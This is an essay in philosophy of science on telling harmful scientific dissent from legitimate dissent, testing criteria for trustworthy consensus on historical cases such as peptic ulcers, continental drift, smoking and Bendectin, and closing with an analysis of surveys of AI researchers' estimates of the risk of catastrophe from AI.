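According to Biddle and Leuschner, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting the IPCC's fourth report. It is hard to say why the offer seems wrong. Scientists often try to get a particular result because an accepted theory leads them to expect it. The financial motive doesn't explain it by itself either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that a desire for fame or reward can improve research by spreading scientists over different approaches, as long as they also care about the truth.

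Dissenters who cared only about money or politics would probably do harm. But outsiders can rarely establish that a dissenter has no other motives, and some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say. Miller has the same worry about Oreskes's proposal that dissent is inappropriate when dissenters act in bad faith and have a conflict of interest. He also doubts that outsiders could apply Longino's norm that dissenters must respond to criticism, because dissenters usually do respond, and judging whether their answers are adequate takes expertise.

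### Inductive risk

Biddle and Leuschner base their own test on inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough based on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

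If values always enter into such decisions, a company could defend any study by saying that it weighs the risks differently. Biddle and Leuschner discuss research on low doses of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies linked the chemical to harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen.

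The choice of rat affects how much evidence a finding of no harm provides. Suppose, for illustration, that a study with suitable rats detects a harmful chemical 80% of the time and wrongly reports harm from a safe one 5% of the time. A finding of no harm is then nearly five times as likely if the chemical is safe as if it is harmful (95% against 20%). If insensitive rats reduce the detection rate to 10%, the ratio falls to 1.06, and the finding gives an outsider almost no evidence that the chemical is safe.

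Torsten Wilholt, another philosopher, argues that such a study is biased because it breaks toxicologists' shared convention of using test animals that respond to the type of substance under study. Conventions like this let scientists judge how reliable a result is without knowing the person who produced it.

### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental, on Biddle and Leuschner's account, if all of these hold:

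1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the public's expense.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different parties.

The conditions are jointly sufficient, so dissent that fails one of them may still be detrimental.

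McIntyre and McKitrick's 2005 paper is Biddle and Leuschner's main example. Mann and his colleagues had used principal component analysis, a technique that reduces a large dataset to a few patterns. McIntyre and McKitrick argued that the hockey-stick shape appeared only because of how the team had centred its tree-ring data. Biddle and Leuschner reply that the critics' own rule for choosing which patterns to keep excluded one that described global warming. In their view, this violated the basic standard that researchers must make sure the data they discard is noise.

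As for the other conditions, wrongly rejecting human-caused warming would expose people to floods, droughts and rising seas. Analysing the data in a way that hides warming protects companies from needless regulation, but makes the public more likely to face a real danger unprepared. Needless regulation would mostly hurt industries with high emissions, while unchecked warming would mostly hurt people in poor countries and future generations. Biddle and Leuschner concede that the division isn't complete, since consumers would also pay for needless regulation.

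The example fits less neatly than they suggest. The 2003 paper disputed one reconstruction of past temperatures, and the case for human-caused warming doesn't depend on that reconstruction. Wrongly rejecting it would have had severe consequences only if people thought this discredited the whole theory. Some politicians did, including Senator James Inhofe, who used the paper to oppose a climate bill. Much of the harm therefore came from how other people used the research.

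### What actually causes the harm

Biddle and Leuschner partly anticipate this point. They imagine a shoddy paper denying Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative. The paper would hardly slow physics down, because no powerful group has a stake in the answer and nobody would summon physicists before Congress. They also say their conditions are linked to harm only because of how society currently works. If well-funded networks didn't spread dissenting research and politicians didn't use it against scientists, dissent could meet all four conditions and do little damage.

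Le Bihan and Amadi (2016), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, conclude that skewed science and its effective dissemination to the public reliably distinguish harmful dissent from other dissent. Severe consequences and political or commercial agendas can contribute to the harm, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, adds that values and interests inevitably enter into policy-relevant science, so their presence can't identify harmful dissent.

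This seems a better account of the cause. A biased study takes up researchers' time only if people read it, and it can occupy a field for years if newspapers and senators repeat it. But an outsider still has to work out whether the research is skewed, and for that she needs to know which standards the dissenters should have followed.

### When the standards are in dispute

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. Miller sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021). People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, threaten drug companies' profits, so their dissent doesn't protect producers. Climate scepticism suits oil companies but not companies that sell alternative energy. As Miller notes,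 the HIV and vaccine cases don't refute a set of sufficient conditions, but a test that misses such clear cases isn't very useful.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also point out that the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one group sees a signal where the other sees noise. This happened in the hockey stick dispute, where each side accused the other of making a statistical choice that produced the result it wanted. An outsider can't use the second condition to decide between them unless she can judge the statistics or trusts someone who can.

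Miller worries that the convention may be wrong for the case. Scientists often call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. In tests of whether a chemical is harmful, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm. Miller thinks society may sometimes reasonably prefer a threshold of 7%, or presume that a chemical is dangerous until someone shows it is safe. A dissenter who warned of a danger on weaker evidence would break the convention, and might be right to do so.

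Wilholt regards such a convention as somewhat arbitrary but binding once scientists have adopted it. Miller replies that it is arbitrary only within a range. A threshold of 6% would have worked as well as 5%, but with a threshold of 45%, results barely better than chance would count as discoveries.

### Miller's criteria

Miller therefore proposes three conditions of his own, and considers dissent inappropriate if it fails any one of them:

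- Political legitimacy: the process that produced the dissenting view, and any process by which a government adopted it, was politically legitimate. Massive lobbying, for example, could violate this condition.
- Fairness: the risks of accepting the dissent, and the resulting harms and benefits, would fall fairly on different groups in society.
- Workable evidential thresholds: the dissenters' standards allow researchers to reach meaningful conclusions, and aren't knowingly likely to rule out certain results in advance.

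In his 2024 book, Miller responds to a criticism by Daniel Hicks by adding that researchers must be able to reach these conclusions "in a timely manner". The addition should help against critics who keep asking for one more study.

The condition on thresholds is the most useful of the three because it concerns the evidence directly. Miller's example is an industry researcher who fed ladybugs maize that had been genetically modified to kill rootworms. After eight days, almost all the ladybugs were dead. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days, which made a finding of harm very unlikely, and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybugs.

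The other two conditions fit less well with Miller's stated aim of identifying dissent that is bad for knowledge, rather than morally or politically bad. A company might lobby heavily for a claim that is true and well supported. Miller answers that value judgements shape research, so flawed values lead to flawed claims. That is plausible when the values influenced the methods, as they may have in the choice of rats. But if a dissenter used sound methods, her claim isn't more likely to be wrong just because a mistake would mostly hurt the poor, though that risk is a reason to demand more evidence before acting on it.

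Whether a risk is unfair can also depend on who is right. Some HIV deniers claim that AIDS drugs cause the symptoms doctors attribute to the virus, and South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki based health policy on the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. Treatment would expose patients to an unfair risk if the deniers were right, but withholding it exposes them to one if the doctors are right. Miller proposes judging fairness by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge.

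### Explaining the majority and the dissent separately

Tucker's and Miller's accounts of consensus both suggest how to make that judgement. As Miller explains, an outsider should ask whether knowledge best explains the agreement among everyone except the dissenters, and whether something else, such as financial interest, best explains the dissent. If so, she may still infer that the majority has knowledge. Miller thinks the consensus that HIV causes AIDS passes this test. He attributes the dissent to a few scientists' personal investment in their theory and the political support they gained, though he doesn't present the evidence for this explanation.

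How much dissent should lower an outsider's confidence in a claim depends on who dissents. Suppose the majority's agreement is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. Critics on a company's payroll would reject the claim 95% of the time if it were true and always if it were false, so their dissent would lower the ratio only to 19. Critics with no stake in the answer would reject a true claim 20% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so their dissent would lower the ratio from 20 to 5. An outsider who started at even odds should be 95% confident in the claim if the critics are paid and 83% confident if they have no stake.

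She also has to investigate the majority's interests, or she could dismiss any minority by finding out who funds it. Sometimes neither side has knowledge, as Miller says of Copernicus and his opponents. Copernicus was right that the earth goes round the sun, but he couldn't explain why it seems to stand still. The Church, meanwhile, helped to maintain the opposing consensus by blocking alternatives.

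Someone may look for a mistake because she has an interest in finding one, and the mistake may still be real. If a paid critic points out an error in a calculation, other people can check it. The test is therefore best for deciding how much weight to give a dissenter's opinion, and experts still have to answer her argument.

### False, harmful or fit to suppress

Whether a dissent is false, whether it harms inquiry and whether anyone may suppress it are separate questions. Oswald Avery's critics were wrong to doubt that DNA can transform bacteria, but they helped science by identifying a gap in his evidence. A company that sends a regulator's scientists excessive demands for data wastes their time, even if its product turns out to be safe.

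Suppressing a harmful dissent may do more harm than the dissent itself. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, a 2014 paper by de Melo-Martín and Intemann, calls efforts to minimise or discourage dissent "both misguided and dangerous". One danger is that censors will pick the wrong targets. Suppose one dissent in ten is harmful, and a test flags 90% of the harmful ones but also 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 dissents, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 90 others. Suppression would also make the remaining agreement weaker evidence, because outsiders could no longer tell whether critics had been persuaded or silenced.

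Leuschner replied in 2018 that worries about wrongly disqualifying dissent are reasonable, but that one form of targeting is necessary: exposing manufactured dissent, because neither scientists nor the public can otherwise recognise it. Nash (2018), in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, also defends some targeting and calls for a more nuanced approach that considers context.

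Leuschner's proposal is much milder than censorship, and outsiders need this information to judge what a dissenter's opinion is worth. But demands for disclosure can become harassment. In his letter to Mann, Barton asked for funding sources too. A rule that authors must name their funders when they publish, whichever side they take, is harder to abuse than an investigation of particular scientists.

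Miller agrees with de Melo-Martín and Intemann that targeting even inappropriate dissent may be unwise, and that addressing its causes, where possible, may be better. If Le Bihan and Amadi are right about those causes, much can be done about them without silencing anyone. Scientists can answer an objection in full once and refer later critics to that answer. Journalists can ask who paid for a study and whether specialists have already replied to it. Universities can pay for legal help when a politician sends their researchers threatening letters.

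## How the conditions fare against past consensuses

If Miller's conditions work, consensuses that lasted should score higher on them than ones that scientists later overturned. To check this fairly, we have to choose a date for each case and use only what an outsider could have found out by then. The scores are rough, and another careful person might give different ones.

### Stomach acid and peptic ulcers

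From the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid was the main cause of peptic ulcers. An outsider in 1975 would have had little reason to doubt them. They shared methods of diagnosis and treatment, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and reducing acid relieved patients' pain. Palmer's 1954 study had found no sign of the suspected bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 people. His stain showed these bacteria poorly, but few outsiders could have known that.

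Some evidence went against the consensus. Pathologists had occasionally seen bacteria in human stomachs, and ulcers often came back when treatment stopped. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, gave ulcer patients antibiotics from 1958 but could not get his results published. Even so, an outsider would probably have scored the consensus well on shared standards, fairly well on evidence and somewhat lower on diversity, because the specialists had similar training even though they worked in many countries. She would therefore have trusted a consensus that was wrong.

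The Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall grew them in a laboratory in 1982. Marshall swallowed some in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials then showed that ulcers seldom returned once antibiotics had cleared the infection, and a National Institutes of Health conference recommended antibiotics in 1994. Doctors no longer believe that acid is the main cause of ulcers, but they still believe it contributes, and they usually prescribe a drug that reduces it along with the antibiotics.

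To explain why the mistake lasted so long, Miller points to Palmer's status, accepted physiology and the drug companies' interest in a lifelong treatment. He contrasts this with two other explanations. The philosopher Paul Thagard holds that the bacterial theory lacked explanatory coherence until the mid-1980s, meaning that it didn't fit well with the evidence and the rest of medicine. Zollman blames the rapid spread of results like Palmer's, which in his model can lead everyone to abandon a good theory at once. Miller complains that both men leave out status and money without saying why.

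The order of events helps to decide between these explanations. *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (Šešelja and Straßer) gives the usual account, in which researchers pursued both theories until 1954 and neither had met with decisive success or severe refutation. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) used digital analysis to study what researchers wrote about the causes of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's paper, and found that they had already abandoned the bacterial theory. If so, neither Palmer's status nor the speed at which his result spread can explain why they dropped it. Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't show the dangers of too much communication, and they suspect that other historical examples of this danger may be hard to find.

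Similarly, commercial interest can't have created the consensus, though it may have helped to keep it going. Cimetidine, the first hugely profitable drug for reducing stomach acid, went on sale only in 1976. The most likely reasons doctors first agreed are therefore physiology and the weak evidence for bacteria. An outsider would have had the least grounds for objecting to these reasons, because they look just like the reasons behind a sound consensus.

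### The rejection of continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass. Their coastlines fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations appear on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists nevertheless rejected the theory until the 1960s, and they had some good objections. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also claimed that Greenland was drifting by more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres at most.

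An outsider in 1930 could still have seen that the opposite view, that the continents had never moved, was not secure. Its supporters disagreed about standards of evidence. Physicists wanted a mechanism, while many field geologists gave more weight to rocks and fossils. To explain why separate continents shared fossils, supporters proposed land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. But geophysicists believed that continents float on denser rock, so a land bridge shouldn't sink. The agreement was also partly regional. American geologists were especially hostile to drift, while Alexander du Toit in South Africa supported Wegener after comparing rocks on both sides of the South Atlantic. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had also suggested a possible mechanism, in which slow currents of hot rock might carry the continents along.

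Miller's conditions therefore lead to the right warning in this case. The warning was easier to reach, though, because many geologists probably thought only that Wegener hadn't proved his theory. They were right about that, but it was a mistake to treat the unproved theory as refuted.

In the 1950s, magnetism preserved in old rocks suggested that the continents had moved relative to one another. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained magnetic stripes on the sea floor as a record of new rock spreading outwards from mid-ocean ridges. Surveys soon found the same stripes mirrored on either side of a ridge, and most geologists had changed their minds by about 1970.

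### Smoking, HIV and climate change

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar patients who didn't. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered in 1959 that if smokers were nine times as likely to get lung cancer, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of one that was.

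By 1964, when a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, researchers had also followed large groups of healthy people for years and produced tumours in animals with tobacco tar. The tobacco industry had been able to veto nominees, and half of the committee's ten members smoked. The consensus therefore does well on all three conditions. According to The Conversation, tobacco companies knew of the health risks from their own research while paying to cast doubt on them. This makes the consensus look even stronger, but an outsider in 1964 couldn't have known about the companies' research.

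Doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Researchers in Paris isolated the virus in 1983, and American researchers linked it firmly to the disease a year later. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg became the chief dissenter, blaming recreational drugs and AIDS treatments. British haemophiliacs provided a good test, because clotting products had infected some of them with HIV and not others. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 died each year before 1985. The rate stayed the same among the uninfected, but by the early 1990s it had risen to 81 in 1,000 among the infected. From 1996, combinations of drugs aimed at the virus greatly reduced deaths.

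In 2000 more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. The organisers asked people who worked for commercial companies not to sign, a sensible way to deal with the most obvious bias, since drug companies profit from the claim. An outsider in 1984 would have had much less reason to accept the claim, with hardly any evidence from treatment and only a few laboratories to rely on.

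The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took years to reach its present view. In 1990 it thought scientists were unlikely to detect the effect of human emissions unequivocally for at least a decade. In 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2007 it put the chance that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming at more than 90%. By then the evidence included basic physics, past climates and the pattern of warming at different heights in the atmosphere. The national academies of eleven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had endorsed the main conclusion. The governments of these countries had different interests in that conclusion, which partly makes up for the lack of political variety among climate scientists.

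### Bendectin

Merrell withdrew its morning sickness drug Bendectin in 1983, while families were suing the company over birth defects. From the mid-1980s scientists came to agree that the drug did not cause the defects, and American courts relied partly on this agreement when they ruled for Merrell.

In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* (2016), Miller argued that this consensus was not based on knowledge. He takes no position on whether the drug was harmful. Most of the studies of mothers and babies from 1981 to 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. But of nine animal studies from 1981 to 1988, four found harm, three found none and two were inconclusive. In 1985 nine toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* that they doubted anyone had established the drug's safety. Animal research practically stopped anyway, because courts increasingly refused to consider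 it. Miller concludes that one line of evidence displaced the others, and that in practice only epidemiologists had agreed. The consensus therefore meets neither the consilience condition nor the diversity condition.

The legal scholar Joseph Sanders, whose history of the lawsuits Miller draws on, thinks the animal studies supported the human ones. Whether Sanders or Miller is right depends on how often animal tests raise false alarms. Such tests use very large doses, at which almost any substance does harm. Suppose an animal study finds harm 90% of the time if a drug is dangerous to people and 50% of the time if it is safe. Four positive results and three negative ones are then about twelve times as likely if the drug is safe. If the figures are 70% and 40%, the same results are slightly more likely if the drug is dangerous. The toxicologists and epidemiologists seem to have disagreed about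 this sort of question, so the consensus was also weak on shared standards, which Miller does not say.

Schachtman Law's *Diclegis and Vacuous Philosophy of Science*, a post on a lawyer's blog, attacks Miller's analysis. A later post, Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), says that roughly half of all pregnant women took Bendectin for several years, and that the rate of birth defects did not change when Merrell withdrew it. The blog is partisan, but this kind of evidence is useful because, unlike many of the other studies, it doesn't depend on mothers' memories of what they took. If 3% of babies would have had a serious defect without the drug and the drug doubled the risk, the overall rate would have dropped from 4.5% to 3%, which doctors would almost certainly have noticed. If the drug raised the risk by only 5%, the rate would have dropped from 3.08% to 3%, too little for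 anyone to notice.

Schachtman Law claims that the consensus on Bendectin was nearly universal by 1989. An outsider should have kept an open mind in 1985, when toxicologists were openly dissenting. By 1989 she had good reason to think that Bendectin was not a major cause of birth defects, but because of the human data, not the consensus. This is consistent with Miller's conclusion, since he denies only that the agreement added anything to the evidence. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

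### British advice on lockdowns

In early 2020, British advisers agreed that a lockdown would be ineffective and impractical. The agreement lasted only a few weeks, and the government imposed a lockdown on 23 March. At the start of that month, an outsider would have scored the consensus badly on evidence and diversity. The advisers were a small national group relying on uncertain forecasts, including forecasts of how long people would put up with restrictions, and China had already adopted a very different policy.

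In the 2021 report that Miller quotes, the House of Commons committees inferred groupthink from the agreement between advisers and ministers. Taken literally, this is a poor inference, because advisers and ministers would also have agreed if the advice had been sound. The committees' complaint that Britain paid too little attention to other countries is a better reason to suspect groupthink. But the committees were writing after the policy had changed, when it was much easier to see which foreign examples mattered.

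### Comparing the scores

| Agreed claim | Date scored | Shared standards | Varied evidence | Social diversity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid is the main cause of ulcers | 1975 | Strong | Fairly strong | Partial | Overturned |
| Continents do not drift | 1930 | Partial | Weak | Partial | Overturned |
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1964 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Upheld |
| HIV causes AIDS | 2000 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Upheld |
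| Human activity warms the climate | 2007 | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong | Upheld |
| Bendectin does not cause birth defects | 1989 | Partial | Partial | Weak | No good evidence of harm since; basis of consensus disputed |
| A lockdown would not work in Britain | Early March 2020 | Partial | Weak | Weak | Government changed policy within weeks |

Excluding Bendectin and the lockdown advice, where the outcome is less clear, the conditions give the right answer in four of five cases. That is only one more than someone would have got right by trusting every consensus, and someone who tossed a coin for each case would have had a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

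### Vickers's criterion

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes a simpler test that requires at least 95% agreement in a large, international and diverse scientific community. Scientists count as agreeing only if they are willing to call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers argues that outsiders should not try to assess the evidence themselves. He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned, despite plenty of opportunity.

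Vickers's test and Miller's give the same result in most of the seven cases. The claims about HIV and climate change very probably pass Vickers's test today. The rejection of continental drift failed it because geologists such as du Toit and Holmes dissented, and the British advice failed it because it was the view of a small national group. Bendectin may be an exception. If the consensus really was nearly universal by 1989, the claim might have passed Vickers's test while failing Miller's, depending partly on whether the relevant community included toxicologists.

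The acid theory of ulcers is the hardest case for Vickers. By 1975 the doctors who treated ulcers were a large and international group, and perhaps 95% of them would have called it a fact that acid was the main cause, though nobody surveyed them. Vickers could reply that many would have added qualifications, or that the group was not diverse enough. But he sets no threshold for diversity, so a defender of his criterion could claim too little diversity whenever a consensus was later rejected.

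His perfect record is also hard to interpret without a list of the claims that met the standard. Even if one in twenty such claims were going to fail, a set of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing no failures. And few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the Second World War, so most claims that meet the standard have had less than a century to fail.

The two tests measure different things. Suppose thousands of scientists from forty countries accept a claim because of one method that nobody has checked. The claim could pass Vickers's test, but Miller would mark it down for lack of varied evidence. Vickers might answer that a diverse community would have checked the method, but the ulcer case weakens that reply. Miller's conditions also apply to many claims with well under 95% agreement, which are often the ones people need help with.

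The figure would lose its value if scientists aimed for it, as Vickers admits and Miller stresses. Miller adds that the criterion assumes science will keep the features that have made it successful, and Vickers would need a way to identify them.

Scientists have more reason to try to influence the measured level of agreement now that Vickers can measure it quickly. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus*, he and his colleagues surveyed scientists at institutions in 12 countries, using a ten-second format. They received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, which the university calls the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists. But about two-thirds did not reply, so if 95% of those who reply to such a survey endorse a claim, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 32% to 98%.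 The extremes are unlikely, but a modest difference between those who reply and those who don't could easily move the result across the threshold. Scientists who know that policymakers are watching the figure may also answer with that in mind.

### Why famous cases are a poor test

Philosophers discuss ulcers and continental drift because they are striking failures of consensus. Suppose that 90% of lasting consensuses pass Miller's test, as do 30% of those later overturned. In a collection with equal numbers of each, 75% of the consensuses that pass are right, compared with only 12.5% of those that fail. But if only 5% of all consensuses are eventually overturned, 98% of those that pass are right, and so are 73% of those that fail. Someone who learned the test from famous cases would therefore distrust far too many sound consensuses.

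Hindsight also affects the scores. Lykoudis's unpublished work is easy to describe as suppressed evidence now that we know he was on the right track. Many other doctors in the 1960s had unusual ulcer treatments that did not work, and an outsider would have had no obvious way to pick him out. Similarly, a statistician in 1955 could have taken Fisher's objection to the evidence on smoking seriously, though it now looks stubborn.

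The cases are not independent of the conditions either. Miller used the ulcer consensus to argue against Tucker's account and developed his own in response. His conditions still fit that case rather badly if we score it without hindsight. Bendectin is a better test in one respect, because Miller had already published his account when he applied it. But he chose and scored the case himself, and it can't show whether his conditions predict error, since nobody has shown that the consensus was wrong.

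### Finding consensus in citations

Historians can reduce the effect of hindsight by using records made at the time. Shwed and Bearman did this in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) by searching for clusters of citations. As scientists reach a consensus, the divisions between camps that mostly cite their own papers matter less to the citation network as a whole.

The method builds on a measure called modularity, which is roughly the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share that would do so if authors cited papers at random. If a field has two camps of equal size and 90 of its 100 citations stay within a camp, when chance would produce 50, its modularity is 0.4. If only 55 do, its modularity is 0.05, and the field looks united.

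Shwed and Bearman tried the method on claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, their reply to critics, describes three patterns. Climate research moved in a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat, because scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. If Shwed and Bearman are right, citations might help to distinguish a real dispute from one that outsiders are prolonging.

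A small example shows why Bruggeman and his colleagues want to separate friendly citations from hostile ones. Suppose the two camps make 100 citations, 50 within a camp and 50 attacking the other side. The modularity is zero, so the field looks united even though it is bitterly divided. Leaving out the hostile citations raises modularity to 0.5, the highest possible value for two equal camps. Scientists usually cite work they build on, so the error may often be small, but it would be largest in the heated disputes where outsiders most need help.

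Even a perfect version of this method would show only when scientists came to agree, not whether they agreed because of knowledge. A citation network of ulcer research in 1975 would presumably have shown agreement. But the method could help researchers test Miller's conditions by helping them choose the date at which to score each consensus.

### How to run a fair test

A fair test of Miller's conditions would have to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. It could work like this:

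1. Researchers draw several hundred claims at random from textbooks and review articles published in, say, 1970, and check that nearly all specialists then accepted them.
2. For each claim, an assistant collects documents from before the end of that year, including dissenting papers and information about funding. The assistant disguises famous names and substances where possible.
3. At least two coders, who don't know what happened later, score each condition separately using written rules. They also say whether they recognised the case.
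4. A different team decides whether the claim has held up, without seeing the scores. It relies as far as possible on later evidence from methods that were not available in 1970.
5. The researchers announce in advance how they will combine the scores and what result would count against the conditions.

The date in the second step matters because, as Lamers, Boyack and colleagues note, even the most settled knowledge was once debated. A file on smoking that ended in 1951 would deserve a different score from one that ended in 1964. In the fourth step, if the later team only asks what scientists believe today, it will be testing one consensus against another. Repeated predictions or the results of treatment would be better evidence, but many claims will still have to stay unresolved.

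Scoring social diversity would be the hardest part, because old papers seldom name their funders. *Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2021) compares the collaborators and research topics of scientists who accept the consensus on climate change with those of scientists who reject it. Coders could use similar records to see whether the people who agreed in 1970 belonged to one circle of collaborators or several.

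The sample would also need to be large. If 5% of claims fall, a sample of 400 contains only about 20 failures. If six of those passed Miller's test, the true pass rate among failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. It would take less work to copy Doll and Hill's design, by collecting as many overturned claims as possible and comparing them with similar claims that lasted. The researchers would then have to correct for having included so many failures.

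Finally, they would have to compare the conditions with simpler rules. If almost all the claims in the sample lasted, trusting every consensus would almost always be right, and Miller's conditions would be useful only if they picked out the exceptions. The conditions would also have to predict better than the size of the majority alone, which is much easier for an outsider to find out. Scoring each condition separately would show whether social diversity helps predict which claims last even after accounting for the variety of the evidence, as Miller thinks it does.

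## What AI experts agree on about catastrophe, and whether they share standards

In each of the historical cases, an outsider knew which claim the experts agreed on. With AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss caused by AI, she first has to find this out. AI researchers might agree that catastrophe deserves serious attention, that it has some particular probability, or that it is likely. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can worry about AI catastrophe without expecting it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

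### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and that about 10% replied. The main question asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the source for the question's wording, which it quotes from the previous survey.

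The answers varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave it at least 25%. Most of those who replied evidently think catastrophe is unlikely, so the survey doesn't support the claim that AI researchers expect it.

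Worry has grown since the previous survey, in 2023, when the median was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to that survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The change in the median may exaggerate how much worry has grown. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of them change their minds.

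With so few replies, the result also depends on who replied. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% among respondents would correspond to only 34% of everyone invited. If they were half as likely to reply, it would correspond to 68%. In both cases a large part of the field sees more than a negligible risk, but that part may not be a majority. The team that ran the survey also thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

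Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion piece about the 2023 survey, argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But as Portfolio points out, a researcher can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other things day to day.

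In the survey, 72% of researchers favoured more research on AI safety. This is the survey's best evidence that they want the risk of catastrophe taken seriously, but safety research covers much more than catastrophe. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents also split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its current pace.

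### Other catastrophes and other deadlines

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gets much lower figures from its own panel of experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The panel also differs in membership from the AI Impacts sample. Of the 277 experts who took part in an earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists. The others were economists, people working in industry and staff of policy think tanks.

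One person could consistently give both answers, because the questions differ. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050, a 3% chance that it will do so later, and a 5% chance that people will permanently lose power to AI without mass deaths. She should answer 2% to the Institute's question about 2050 and 10% to AI Impacts, whose main question sets no deadline and also counts disempowerment.

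Experts give much higher probabilities of catastrophe when the definition includes less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and counted outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophes. The experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an outsider can learn very little about extinction from these estimates. Even the collapse of civilisation would differ from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to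 kill all the survivors.

Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was a 20% chance of having neither regulation nor a slowdown, and no danger otherwise, his overall estimate would be 14%.

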